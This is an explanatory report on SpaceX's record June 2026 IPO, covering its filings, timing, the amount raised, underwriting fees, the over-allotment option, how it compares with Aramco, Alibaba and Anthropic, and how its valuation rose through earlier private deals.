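# The 2026 SpaceX IPO: Size, Valuation and Timing

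## The company and the kind of share sale it made

In June 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and artificial intelligence company, held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. News that SpaceX had filed confidentially broke on April 1. The company set the price at $135 a share on June 11, and trading opened on the Nasdaq exchange on June 12. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares for $75 billion, at a price that valued the whole company at about $1.77 trillion.

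### What investors bought

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the eventual aim of settling people on Mars. By the time of the sale, its shares covered three businesses, and it reports the results of each as a separate segment.

Space is the launch business, which includes the partly reusable Falcon rockets, the Dragon capsule for cargo and astronauts, and Starship, a far larger rocket that had made 12 test flights but had not begun delivering payloads to orbit. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 3 offering document, the company had launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit in each year since 2023. Connectivity is mainly Starlink, which sells internet access through about 9,600 satellites in low orbit and had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026.

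The last of the three segments, AI, centers on xAI, a company founded in 2023 that develops the Grok language models. xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also includes in the segment the group's AI computing capacity, housed in data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. Investors who wanted only Starlink, whose segment was the only one with an operating profit in 2025, had to buy into the other two businesses as well.

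A buyer normally adds an acquired firm's results to its own from the day of the purchase. But Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, and because the deals were between companies under common control, SpaceX recast its accounts for earlier years as though the three had always been combined. The 2025 figures therefore include a full year of xAI, which SpaceX did not own until 2026, and do not match the revenue of the rocket and satellite company that investors knew before the merger.

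SpaceX reported these group results on the recast basis, here in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14.02 | 18.67 | 4.07 | 4.69 |
| Operating profit or loss | 0.47 | −2.59 | 0.03 | −1.94 |
| Net profit or loss | 0.79 | −4.94 | −0.53 | −4.28 |
| Cash from operations | 5.78 | 6.79 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Capital expenditure | 11.16 | 20.74 | 4.14 | 10.11 |

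Revenue grew by a third in 2025 and by about 15% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The net loss for that quarter was nearly as large as the loss for all of 2025. The last two rows matter most for understanding why the company sold shares. Operations brought in about $1 billion of cash in the quarter, and SpaceX spent $10 billion on equipment and buildings. It had $15.9 billion of cash left at the end of March, enough for a little over five months at that pace without new borrowing.

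SpaceX sold only primary shares, which are new shares issued by the company. In many IPOs, founders and early backers also sell some of their own shares, and the company gets nothing for those. SpaceX received all of the buyers' money, less fees and expenses, and planned to spend it on AI computing, launch sites and vehicles, and more satellites.

### The steps of a US offering

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It does so on Form S-1, which includes a prospectus for investors that describes the business, the accounts, the risks and the terms of the sale. The company may first submit a draft confidentially, so that the SEC can review it before competitors and the public see it.

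SpaceX filed its draft confidentially. The cover of the draft, SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated March 30 and leaves the price, number of shares and exchange blank. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) and many other accounts give the filing date as April 1, which is actually the date of Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026), a report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

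SEC staff then send the company written comments, and the company answers and revises. The staff check the company's disclosure but don't judge whether the shares are a good investment or fairly priced. McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026), in *Post-mortem*, examined the SpaceX letters after the SEC released them in July. The review ran to four rounds, and the first letter, dated April 24, contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in the accounting firm Deloitte's sample of 50 recent IPOs. That number is less unusual for a complicated company. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, got 55 comments in its first letter. SpaceX published its registration statement on May 20, still without a price.

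The next step is the roadshow, in which executives and bankers present the company to investors and ask for orders. The bankers work for the underwriters, the investment banks that buy the new shares from the company and resell them to investors. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the group of 22 banks. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives June 4 as the start of the roadshow. The company opened a public website that day with the roadshow presentation and a factsheet, according to its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026).

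In most IPOs, the roadshow starts with a price range, and the company and its underwriters set the final price after seeing the orders. The March draft had blanks for a range, but SpaceX instead began the roadshow with a single expected price of $135. It confirmed that price on June 11 in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which was required before any sale could go through. The $135 is the offer price, which every buyer in the IPO paid per share.

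The underwriters then decide how many shares each investor gets. An investor who asks for 1,000 may get 100 or none, and anyone left out can only buy later, at the market price. SpaceX had the underwriters set aside up to 5% of the shares for certain employees and for people its executives picked.

Trading began on June 12. Once trading starts, the share price moves with supply and demand, and the money passes between investors without reaching the company. The sale itself closed on June 15, when SpaceX delivered the shares. By then the underwriters had bought all 83,333,333 additional shares available under their over-allotment option, a 30-day right to buy more shares at the offer price, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That purchase brought the total raised to about $86 billion. The 555,555,555 shares sold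 without the option are the base offering.

### Money raised and valuation

The $75 billion is the amount raised by selling shares in the IPO, while the $1.77 trillion is SpaceX's market capitalization, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding. For example, if a bakery chain whose founders own all 960,000 of its shares issues 40,000 new ones and sells them to the public at $10 each, it raises $400,000. The bakery now has 1,000,000 shares at $10 each, so its market capitalization is $10 million, but it has received only $400,000 from the sale.

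The price paid for 40,000 shares is applied to the other 960,000 because every share carries the same claim on the bakery's profits. But that price only had to find buyers for 40,000. Suppose the investors who would pay $10 or more want exactly 40,000 shares in total, and the next 200,000 would find buyers only at $6. If the founders had added 200,000 of their own shares to the sale, all 240,000 would have sold at $6, and the same bakery would have had a market capitalization of $6 million. The founders could not have sold everything they owned at $10, even though their holding is valued at that price.

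This has a limit, because buyers know that the founders may sell one day, and those who expect the price to drop when that happens will bid less now. How much this lowers the price depends on how many buyers plan to hold the shares that long and on whether pessimists can easily bet on a fall.

A company's float is the number of its shares that people can freely trade. An IPO float is usually small at first because existing holders sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time. The SpaceX terms appear in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors. Most existing holders accepted 180 days, with a series of early releases, while Musk and some large shareholders accepted 366 days. The first release, in early August, covered more than 900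 million shares, which Condon (2026) reported would more than double the float.

SpaceX's valuation is its number of shares multiplied by the share price, as in the bakery example. After the base offering, SpaceX had 7.38 billion Class A shares and 5.70 billion Class B shares, or 13.08 billion in total. At $135 each, they were worth $1.765 trillion, which matches the "almost $1.77 trillion" in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Seeks $75 Billion in Record IPO to Fund AI, Launch* (2026). The base offering was 4.2% of those shares. The valuation includes the $75 billion of new cash, just as the bakery's $10 million includes its $400,000.

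The conventional valuation of $1.77 trillion at the offer price is based on 13.08 billion shares, but other counts are defensible. That total includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but will fully own only if SpaceX reaches a series of market capitalization targets and, depending on the block of shares, either establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people or operates data centers off Earth on an enormous scale. Excluding them lowers the valuation to about $1.59 trillion. The total also omits nearly 500 million shares that holders of stock options could still buy from the company, and including those would raise the valuation.

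### Shares with few votes

The IPO sold Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and Musk owns more than 90% of them. SpaceX put his share of the votes at 82.4% after the base offering, down from 85.1%, although he held about 46% of all shares, including restricted ones. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, for European buyers, gives 83.6%, probably based on a later share count. Buyers in the base offering got 4.2% of the shares and less than 1% of the votes. As long as any Class B shares exist, their holders alone elect 51% of the board. The bylaws also keep most shareholder disputes out of ordinary courts and bar class actions.

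Investors who paid $135 a share therefore got a claim on future profits but almost no say in how Musk pursues them. Two days before the pricing, the Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to switch to one vote per share, or at least to end the extra votes after a limited period, which the council's own policy sets at seven years. It argued that stronger shareholder rights might make the share price more attractive and more stable. SpaceX went ahead with both share classes.

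## From the April filing to the June listing

For years Musk refused to take SpaceX public, and the company needed little money from public investors. SpaceX said in its factsheet for the June offering that it had raised only $9 billion in new share capital for its rocket and satellite businesses. Shareholders who wanted cash could sell their shares privately. In December 2025 SpaceX was discussing a private share sale at a valuation of $800 billion, more than double its previous valuation.

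That same month Musk confirmed that the company would go public, without saying when. In late January 2026 the Financial Times reported a mid-June target, in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *SpaceX weighs June IPO timed to planetary alignment and Elon Musk’s birthday* (2026). Five unnamed people told the Financial Times that SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, had been discussing a mid-2026 listing with existing investors since mid-December. They expected SpaceX to raise as much as $50 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, but warned that the figures might change. SpaceX did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

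Some bankers and investors thought June was too soon, since SpaceX still had to file a registration statement and arrange a global roadshow. A few days later the company made the job harder by buying xAI, which meant recasting several years of accounts, but it kept to the June date.

SpaceX submitted the first draft of its registration statement to the SEC on March 30. Bloomberg's *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) reported the filing on April 1. It also cited unnamed people who said SpaceX had promised prospective investors briefings from its executives in April. These were "testing-the-waters" meetings, in which a company gauges large investors' interest before it may sell them shares. SiliconANGLE's summary of the Bloomberg story, *SpaceX reportedly files for $75B public offering* (2026), puts the start of the roadshow in April, probably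 because the writer confused it with these meetings.

### What confidential review hides, and for how long

Congress introduced confidential submissions in the JOBS Act of 2012. According to The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026), the aim was to reduce the costs and risks of going public, including the risk that a company would reveal sensitive information and then delay or cancel its offering. The act allowed these submissions only for companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. The SEC's staff extended them to larger companies in 2017, and SpaceX depended on that extension because its revenue was far above the limit.

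SpaceX submitted a second confidential draft on May 7, after receiving the SEC's first comments, and published its registration statement on May 20. For the 51 days after the first draft, the public had no official access to the company's accounts, risk disclosures or correspondence with the SEC.

A company has to release its earlier drafts when it files publicly, so from May 20 anyone could compare SpaceX's March draft with the new version. The SEC withholds the comment letters until at least 20 business days after it declares the registration effective. It released the SpaceX letters on July 13, the twentieth business day and a month after trading began. That was quick by recent standards. McKenna and Usvyatsky point out that the design software company Figma went public on July 31, 2025, and its letters did not appear until September 25.

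People who bought at the offer price could therefore see what SpaceX had changed, but had to guess which changes the SEC had asked for. McKenna and Usvyatsky published their guesses on May 27 and checked them against the letters in July. They had correctly identified several of the staff's concerns, including risk disclosures, shareholders' rights and tax. But comparing drafts does not reveal questions that a company answers to the staff's satisfaction without changing the document.

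The staff repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not present monthly active users and other performance measures. User numbers matter for X and Grok because advertising and subscription revenue depend on them. In its June factsheet, SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users for the two products combined, so investors cannot determine from that figure how many people use Grok. The correspondence also covered whether SpaceX should report its AI segment in more detail.

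Another subject was the useful life of equipment, meaning the number of years over which a company spreads its cost. A company that spends $10 billion on computers and assumes they will last five years records a cost of $2 billion a year. If it assumes four years, the annual cost rises to $2.5 billion, although the cash spent is the same. SpaceX's AI segment recorded $3.6 billion of depreciation and amortization in 2025, a large amount relative to its operating loss of $6.4 billion. The National Law Review notes that SpaceX revised its disclosure about the useful lives of certain AI assets between the March draft and the May filing. SpaceX also expanded its explanation of the arbitration rules and the limits on shareholder lawsuits.

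Some changes did not come from the SEC. The AI company Anthropic agreed on May 6 to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, so the March draft could not have included that contract. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes a figure that SpaceX removed before the public version, a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt to build its first two Colossus II computing clusters, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX may have deleted the figure because it could not support it well enough, or because it did not want to show competitors its costs.

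No company in Deloitte's sample had received more than 45 comments in its first letter, but some older offerings had drawn more than SpaceX's 56. The catering company Aramark received 84 in 2013 and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba 86 in 2014. The review did not slow SpaceX down much, if at all. The company went from its first draft to its first day of trading in 74 days. McKenna and Usvyatsky used a benchmark of 88 days from a 2013 study by the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald. The National Law Review cites the same study for a range of 75 to 80 days.

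Much of the information leaked despite the confidential filing. Reuters had reviewed excerpts by early May, two weeks before the public could read the filing. The National Law Review objects that selective leaks can shape investors' views before they have a prospectus to check the leaks against. That seems right for SpaceX, whose reported valuation was in the headlines for seven weeks before the company published its combined accounts.

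SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, wrote to the SEC while the filing was still confidential. It worried that the IPO would expose investors, many of them unwillingly, to a company whose value might fall once outsiders could check its finances. The teachers' union AFT (2026) also asked the SEC to examine whether the offering would meet legal requirements for full disclosure and fair treatment of investors.

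After the public filing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, SOC turned to the narrower question of whether the SEC had asked about impairment testing, in which a company checks whether an asset is still worth the value in its accounts. SOC was waiting for the comment letters to find out, but under the SEC's timetable it could not get them until after the sale.

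### From public filing to first trade

A company that has used confidential review must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before its roadshow starts, which gives investors time to read it before executives begin asking for orders. SpaceX published its statement on May 20 and launched the roadshow 15 days later, on June 4, the earliest day the rule allowed.

That was faster than the press had expected. On May 20, Axios expected trading to begin in late June. InvestmentNews' *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026) cited a CNBC report that SpaceX aimed to start its roadshow on June 8. The roadshow lasted a week. Had it started on June 8, trading would have begun on June 16.

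SpaceX still left the share count blank in its first amendment, on June 1, and gave the count and the price only in its second, on June 3. Investors therefore had the price for eight days before the pricing, not 15. Also on June 3, The Business Times' *SpaceX seeks US$75 billion in record IPO to fund AI, launch* (2026) gave June 11 as the date of the sale and June 12 as the start of trading, and SpaceX kept to both dates.

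SpaceX also filed documents in Canada and Japan, and lodged a prospectus in Australia on June 4. It needed approval from Germany's financial regulator before it could sell shares to small investors in seven European countries, and that approval was still pending when it announced the roadshow.

During the quiet period between a company's public filing and the SEC's final clearance, the SEC discourages events that promote the offering and executives generally avoid interviews, according to The Information. In 2004, Playboy alarmed Google's lawyers and bankers by publishing an interview with the company's founders just before its IPO. SpaceX nevertheless posted what it called a "hype video" on X on June 4, and filed it with the SEC along with its roadshow slides. Filing promotional material this way lets a company use it legally alongside the prospectus.

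The last legal step before the sale was for the SEC to declare the registration statement effective. By default, a statement takes effect 20 days after filing, even if the SEC has not finished its review. Companies avoid this with a standard clause that delays the effective date until the SEC acts, and SpaceX had included one since its March draft. A company then asks the SEC to make the registration effective at a time that suits the sale.

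On June 9, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins asking him to delay clearance of the sale. She argued that retirement savers could lose money if SpaceX's valuation faltered and would have little recourse for corporate misconduct. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) page on the letter lists her concerns as a questionable valuation, flawed governance and changes to index fund rules. These were mostly objections to the deal itself, which the SEC's staff do not judge. The SEC declared the registration effective on June 11.

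SpaceX confirmed the price the same day. Trading opened on Friday, June 12, and the sale closed the following Monday, June 15.

The first reports of the filing turned out to be accurate about most of the terms:

| | Reported on April 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | In June | June 12 |
| Exchange | None named | Nasdaq, with a second listing on Nasdaq Texas |
| Amount raised | Up to $75 billion | $75 billion, or about $86 billion with the over-allotment option |
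| Valuation | More than $1.75 trillion | About $1.77 trillion |

The April figures, which Lipschultz and Ludlow reported from their sources, were much closer to the final terms than those the Financial Times's sources gave in January. SpaceX set its own price before the roadshow and kept to it, so someone who knew the company's plan in April already knew most of the result. The accuracy of the April figures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the sources were good at predicting what investors would pay.

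### Why June

SpaceX's factsheet gave a general reason for going public, access to a "full range of debt and equity financing solutions", which doesn't explain why the company chose June. Explanations for the June date came from unnamed people, or from journalists who noticed what else a listing that month would achieve.

The need for cash is the best-supported explanation for the timing. Some of the Financial Times' sources said Musk wanted more money to develop Starship, and at its early-2026 rate of spending SpaceX would have run out of cash around the start of September without new borrowing. But in December, before SpaceX owned xAI and took on its spending, Johnsen was already discussing a mid-2026 listing. The merger therefore can't explain the target date, though SpaceX may have foreseen some of the expense, since it was already telling investors about its plans for data centers in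 orbit. The merger may help explain why the amount SpaceX sought to raise grew from $50 billion to $75 billion.

A June listing also put SpaceX ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies were likely to seek very large sums from many of the same investors, and the first to list would reach those investors before they had committed money to the others. Lipschultz and Ludlow noted that SpaceX would be first, but they quoted no one who said this was why it chose June. Starting the roadshow on the earliest permitted day does not show that SpaceX was racing its rivals, because a company short of cash would do the same.

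Market conditions explain less of the choice of June. In January, the bankers and investors who doubted that date said that any IPO would depend on investor sentiment, which President Trump's tariff threats and pressure on the Federal Reserve had made harder to predict. Sentiment was good by mid-May, at least toward AI companies, when shares in the chip maker Cerebras rose almost 70% on their first day of trading. That may have encouraged SpaceX to go ahead, but it came months too late to have influenced the original choice.

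Five sources told the Financial Times that SpaceX was aiming for mid-June because Jupiter and Venus would appear very close together in the sky for the first time in more than three years. The newspaper put this explanation in its headline. The two planets would appear closest on June 8 and 9, and Mercury would line up with them a few days later. The sources also cited Musk's birthday, June 28, as a reason to choose that month.

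It is unclear how serious Musk was about timing the listing to the conjunction and his birthday. He does joke about business decisions, and the newspaper recalled his 2018 tweet about taking Tesla private at $420 a share, which many people read as a reference to marijuana. But the account came from five people, which makes a joke less likely, and they were right about mid-June more than four months ahead. That does not show they were right about the reason. Benchmarks for an ordinary IPO range from 75 to 88 days after the first draft is submitted, so a company that submitted its draft on March 30 would start trading between June 13 and June 26 anyway. Trading began on June 12, three days after the conjunction and 16 days before Musk's birthday.

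## How much money was raised, and how it compares with earlier offerings

SpaceX held to its June date from January on, but the amount it planned to raise kept growing. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported a target of well over $30 billion. The Financial Times's sources put it at up to $50 billion in January, and press reports in early April ranged from $50 billion to $75 billion. SpaceX settled on $75 billion.

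Between the January report and the June sale, the size of the offering rose by half, from $50 billion to $75 billion, while the valuation rose by about 18%, from $1.5 trillion to almost $1.77 trillion. The January figures imply a sale of 3.3% of the company, which would have raised about $59 billion at the June valuation. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling 4.2%.

Earlier shareholders had paid $81.1 billion for their shares, an average of $6.48 per share, according to SpaceX. That total includes the money investors had put into X and xAI. With the over-allotment option, the IPO provided slightly more than half of all the money that shareholders had ever paid into the combined company.

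### Why the reported totals differ

News reports and company documents give the amount raised as $75 billion, $85.7 billion or $86 billion. The differences come from the extra shares and from the costs of the sale:

| | Shares | Paid by investors | Left after fees and expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 555,555,555 | $75.00 billion | $74.45 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 83,333,333 | $11.25 billion | $11.25 billion |
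| Total | 638,888,888 | $86.25 billion | $85.70 billion |

The base offering was 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for a total of $74,999,999,925. SpaceX evidently chose the price and the $75 billion amount first, since dividing $75 billion by $135 and rounding down gives exactly 555,555,555. The option covered another 15%, the most US industry rules allow.

The $75 billion and $86 billion figures are both gross amounts, meaning what investors paid before costs were deducted. SpaceX's closing announcement of June 15 reported gross proceeds of $85.7 billion, but 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. SpaceX's June 3 offering document had given $85.7 billion as the amount the company would keep after costs if the underwriters used the whole option, so the announcement probably mislabeled the net proceeds as gross. The difference of about $550 million consists of $500 million for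 the banks and roughly $47 million for other expenses.

### How the over-allotment option works

Underwriters usually sell the extra shares to investors at the start, before they have them. If SpaceX's banks did this, they sold about 639 million shares at the offer price, while SpaceX had to supply only 556 million. They would then have owed investors the other 83 million shares, which they could buy from SpaceX at $135 each by using the option, or on the exchange at the market price.

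If the shares had fallen to $120, the banks would have bought the missing shares on the exchange for $10 billion. They had already collected $11.25 billion for those shares, so they would have kept the $1.25 billion difference. Their buying would have helped support the price, and SpaceX would have received only the $75 billion from the base offering. If the price rises, the option protects the banks from buying at a loss.

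SpaceX's shares closed nearly 20% above the offer price on their first day. At the closing price, buying 83 million shares on the exchange would have cost the banks about $2.2 billion more than buying them from SpaceX. The day before trading began, Fortune (2026) called demand for the extra shares "a virtual certainty" and put the full amount raised at just over $86 billion.

The banks had 30 days to use the option, but they used all of it in time for the June 15 closing, after one full day of trading. This meant they could no longer support the price later by buying those shares on the exchange. The offering terms also let them sell more shares than the option covered. They would have had to buy any such shares on the exchange, whatever the price, so banks are more likely to make these extra sales when they fear that a share will fall.

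### What the banks charged

According to the cover of the final prospectus, quoted in orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, the underwriting banks paid SpaceX $134.10 a share and resold the shares to investors at $135. They earned the difference of 90 cents a share, or $500 million on the base offering.

SpaceX paid its banks 0.67% of the $75 billion raised, or about $500 million. The percentage usually falls as offerings get larger, because the work of preparing a prospectus and meeting investors does not grow in proportion to the money raised. Banks typically charge 4% to 7%, according to Outlook Business, which would have come to between $3 billion and $5.25 billion, but those rates are typical of much smaller offerings. A better comparison is Alibaba's 2014 offering, in which the banks received about 1.2%, or $300 million. SpaceX paid a little over half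 that rate but more in dollars.

SpaceX paid the banks no fee on the extra shares. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Strikes Rare Deal to Pay $0 to Bankers for IPO Greenshoe* (2026) describes this as unusual and puts the cost to the banks at $75 million, based on a fee of 90 cents a share. The fee on the whole $86.25 billion was 0.58%. Even without a fee on the extra shares, the banks had reason to use the option, because they would have lost about $2.2 billion by buying the shares on the exchange instead.

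Song (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were expected to receive $100 million each in fees, and Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan $75 million each. The other 17 banks would share the remaining $75 million. All the banks may have accepted a low rate because they expected other business from SpaceX. Fortune predicted that the IPO fees would be only a small part of what Wall Street would earn from the deal.

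### What the money was for

SpaceX sold only primary shares, so it kept all the money after costs. It did not say how much would go to AI computing, launch or satellites, and it told investors that its managers would have "significant flexibility" in how they spent the money.

Past spending is the best guide to how SpaceX would divide it. Its capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, moved heavily toward AI in the three years before the offering:

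| Segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 1.50 | 2.03 | 3.83 | 1.05 |
| Connectivity | 2.46 | 3.50 | 4.18 | 1.33 |
| AI | 0.46 | 5.63 | 12.73 | 7.72 |
| AI's share of the total | 10% | 50% | 61% | 76% |

If SpaceX divided the $85.7 billion as it did its capital expenditure in the first quarter, about $65 billion would go to AI, $11 billion to Connectivity and $9 billion to Space. This probably understates what Starship will get, because SpaceX records much of the rocket's cost as research and development instead. The Space segment spent $3 billion on research and development in 2025, up from 2024 mainly because of Starship. By the time of the offering, SpaceX had invested more than $15 billion in the rocket, less than a fifth of what the IPO raised.

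In the first quarter, SpaceX's capital expenditure exceeded its cash from operations by about $9.1 billion. At that rate, the IPO money would last a little over two years. Anthropic's contract to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, worth $15 billion a year at the full rate, would make the money last longer. But either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and SpaceX's capital expenditure had more than doubled in a year.

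SpaceX planned to pay for two large deals mostly with new shares. In April 2026, it obtained an option to buy Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers, for $60 billion in stock. It had also agreed to buy radio spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar for about 262 million shares plus some cash. At $135 a share, SpaceX would issue 444 million shares for Cursor, so the two deals together would create more new shares than the IPO did. If SpaceX backed out of the Cursor deal, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in cash fees, which would use more of the IPO money than completing the deal.

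### Cash and debt before the sale

SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion at the end of 2025 to $15.85 billion at the end of March 2026, even though new financing brought in $7.1 billion during the quarter. The company used $16.7 billion for investing activities, including $10.1 billion of capital expenditure. Much of the other $6.6 billion probably went into short-term securities, such as government debt, that it can sell quickly.

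SpaceX held $7.8 billion of these securities at the end of March. If it had kept using cash at the first quarter's pace, they would have made its money last until late November instead of the start of September. The company needed a large amount of money, but in June it was not as close to running out as its cash balance alone suggests.

SpaceX also had $29.1 billion of long-term debt. Of that, $20 billion was a bridge loan, short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. The other $9.1 billion or so included obligations tied to AI equipment. FI Desk's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance* dates the loan to March. SpaceX used it to replace expensive debt that had come with X and xAI, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*.

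The $20 billion loan was due in September 2027. Affiliates of all ten banks that led the share sale were involved in the loan, mostly as lenders. This gave the banks a reason beyond their fees to want the IPO to succeed, since a borrower with another $75 billion in cash is much more likely to repay. SpaceX disclosed the connection in its offering document. The company did not plan to use the IPO proceeds to repay the loan, and its estimate of its finances after the sale still included the full debt.

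### The June bond sale

On June 23, eight days after the IPO closed, SpaceX (2026) announced that it had priced its first bond issue, for $25 billion. The bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay interest of 5.35% to 6.65%, or nearly $1.5 billion a year in total. SpaceX said it would use the money to repay the bridge loan in full and put the rest toward fees and general purposes. The bond issue was about $5 billion larger than what SpaceX owed on the loan, and it gave the company at least four more years to repay.

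SpaceX could have repaid the loan from the IPO money. Quartz (2026) put the company's cash at about $100.8 billion. SpaceX borrowed instead, which kept the shareholders' money available for data centers, rockets and satellites but meant paying more interest.

Investors placed about $89 billion of orders for the bonds, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg. They still wanted a fairly high return. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX's Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026) reports that the ten-year bonds yielded 1.4 percentage points more than US government debt, after the banks had lowered that premium by about a quarter of a point.

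A high stock market valuation gives lenders only limited reassurance. Shareholders' gains have no upper limit if SpaceX's plans succeed, but a bondholder who holds a bond to maturity receives at most the agreed interest and the original sum. Bondholders therefore care more about whether the company will have enough cash to pay them. In 2025, SpaceX's capital expenditure exceeded its cash from operations by $14 billion.

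The bond sale was large but not a record. Quartz lists 2026 bond sales of $25 billion by Oracle, about $31.5 billion by Alphabet and about $54 billion by Amazon.

### Comparison with other large offerings

SpaceX held the record for the largest IPO for about five months, until Anthropic broke it on November 18, 2026. The previous record holder was Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, which listed in December 2019. Alibaba held the record before Aramco.

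The 2026-dollar figures below are approximate, based on an assumed rise in US consumer prices of about 40% since Alibaba's offering and 30% since Aramco's.

| | Alibaba, 2014 | Saudi Aramco, 2019 | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base offering | $21.8 billion | $25.6 billion | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| With extra shares | $25.0 billion | $29.4 billion | $86.25 billion | $93.5 billion |
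| With extra shares, in 2026 dollars | $35 billion | $38 billion | $86.25 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Part that went to the company | About $10 billion | None | $86.25 billion | $91.6 billion |
| Share of the company sold in the base offering | 13% | 1.5% | 4.2% | About 5% |
| Valuation at the offer price | $168 billion | $1.7 trillion | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Valuation in 2026 dollars | $235 billion | $2.2 trillion | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |

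SpaceX raised 2.9 times as much as Aramco, whether the extra shares are counted for both companies or for neither. After inflation, it raised about 2.3 times as much. Many accounts of Aramco's IPO give only the original $25.6 billion, because its banks did not use their option on the extra shares until January 2020, a month after the listing. Comparing that figure with SpaceX's $86 billion, which includes the extra shares, inflates the ratio to 3.4.

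The difference is greater when counting only money that went to the company itself. The Saudi government sold all the shares in Aramco's offering and kept the proceeds. Alibaba received about $10 billion from its offering because existing shareholders, including Yahoo, sold more than half the shares. SpaceX received more than eight times as much as Alibaba, or about six times as much after adjusting for inflation.

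SpaceX sold a much smaller stake than Alibaba, which sold 13% of its shares. Selling 13% at $135 a share would have raised about $230 billion, but SpaceX might not have found enough buyers at that price. Aramco sold an even smaller stake than SpaceX and still broke the record because its valuation was so high.

The valuation SpaceX was seeking, which Fortune called the biggest on record, exceeds Aramco's only if inflation is ignored, and then only slightly. In 2026 dollars, Aramco's valuation at its offer price was about $2.2 trillion, a quarter more than SpaceX's. Aramco earned $111 billion in 2018, the last full year before its IPO, while SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025.

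Anthropic's base offering was larger than SpaceX's. Anthropic had increased the offering by about 19% and priced the shares at $83, above its target range, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026); the headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The underwriters also exercised their full option to buy additional shares, and Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $93.5 billion when the sale closed on November 20, 8% more than SpaceX's $86.25 billion. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the stock, but the company still received $91.6 billion, more than SpaceX did.

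Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. But the $26 billion sale was private, so the figure to compare with SpaceX's is the $93.5 billion raised in the public offering.

SpaceX had a higher valuation at its offer price than Anthropic did, $1.77 trillion compared with about $1.5 trillion. Most of that gap closed on Anthropic's first day of trading, when its shares ended at $97.17. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

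## How the price of $135 a share was set

SpaceX's valuation rose from about $350 billion in December 2024 to $1.77 trillion at the offer price in June 2026. *Thrust and Drag* (Pathmanathan, Maglioli and colleagues), a study by the market data firm Intropic, traces the increase through a series of private deals. These deals are uneven evidence of the company's value because buyers paid cash in some, while almost no money changed hands in others.

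On May 4, 2026, SpaceX split each share into five, each worth a fifth as much. Share prices from before that date need to be divided by five to compare them with the $135 offer price, which would have been $675 without the split.

| | Valuation | Share price at the time | Price adjusted for the split | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $350 billion | About $185 | About $37 | Sale of insiders' shares |
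| July 2025 | $400 billion | $212 | $42.40 | Sale of insiders' shares |
| December 2025 | About $800 billion | $421 | $84.20 | Sale of insiders' shares |
| February 2026 | $1.25 trillion, with xAI | $526.59 | $105.32 | Merger between Musk's companies |
| June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | $135 | $135 | Public sale |

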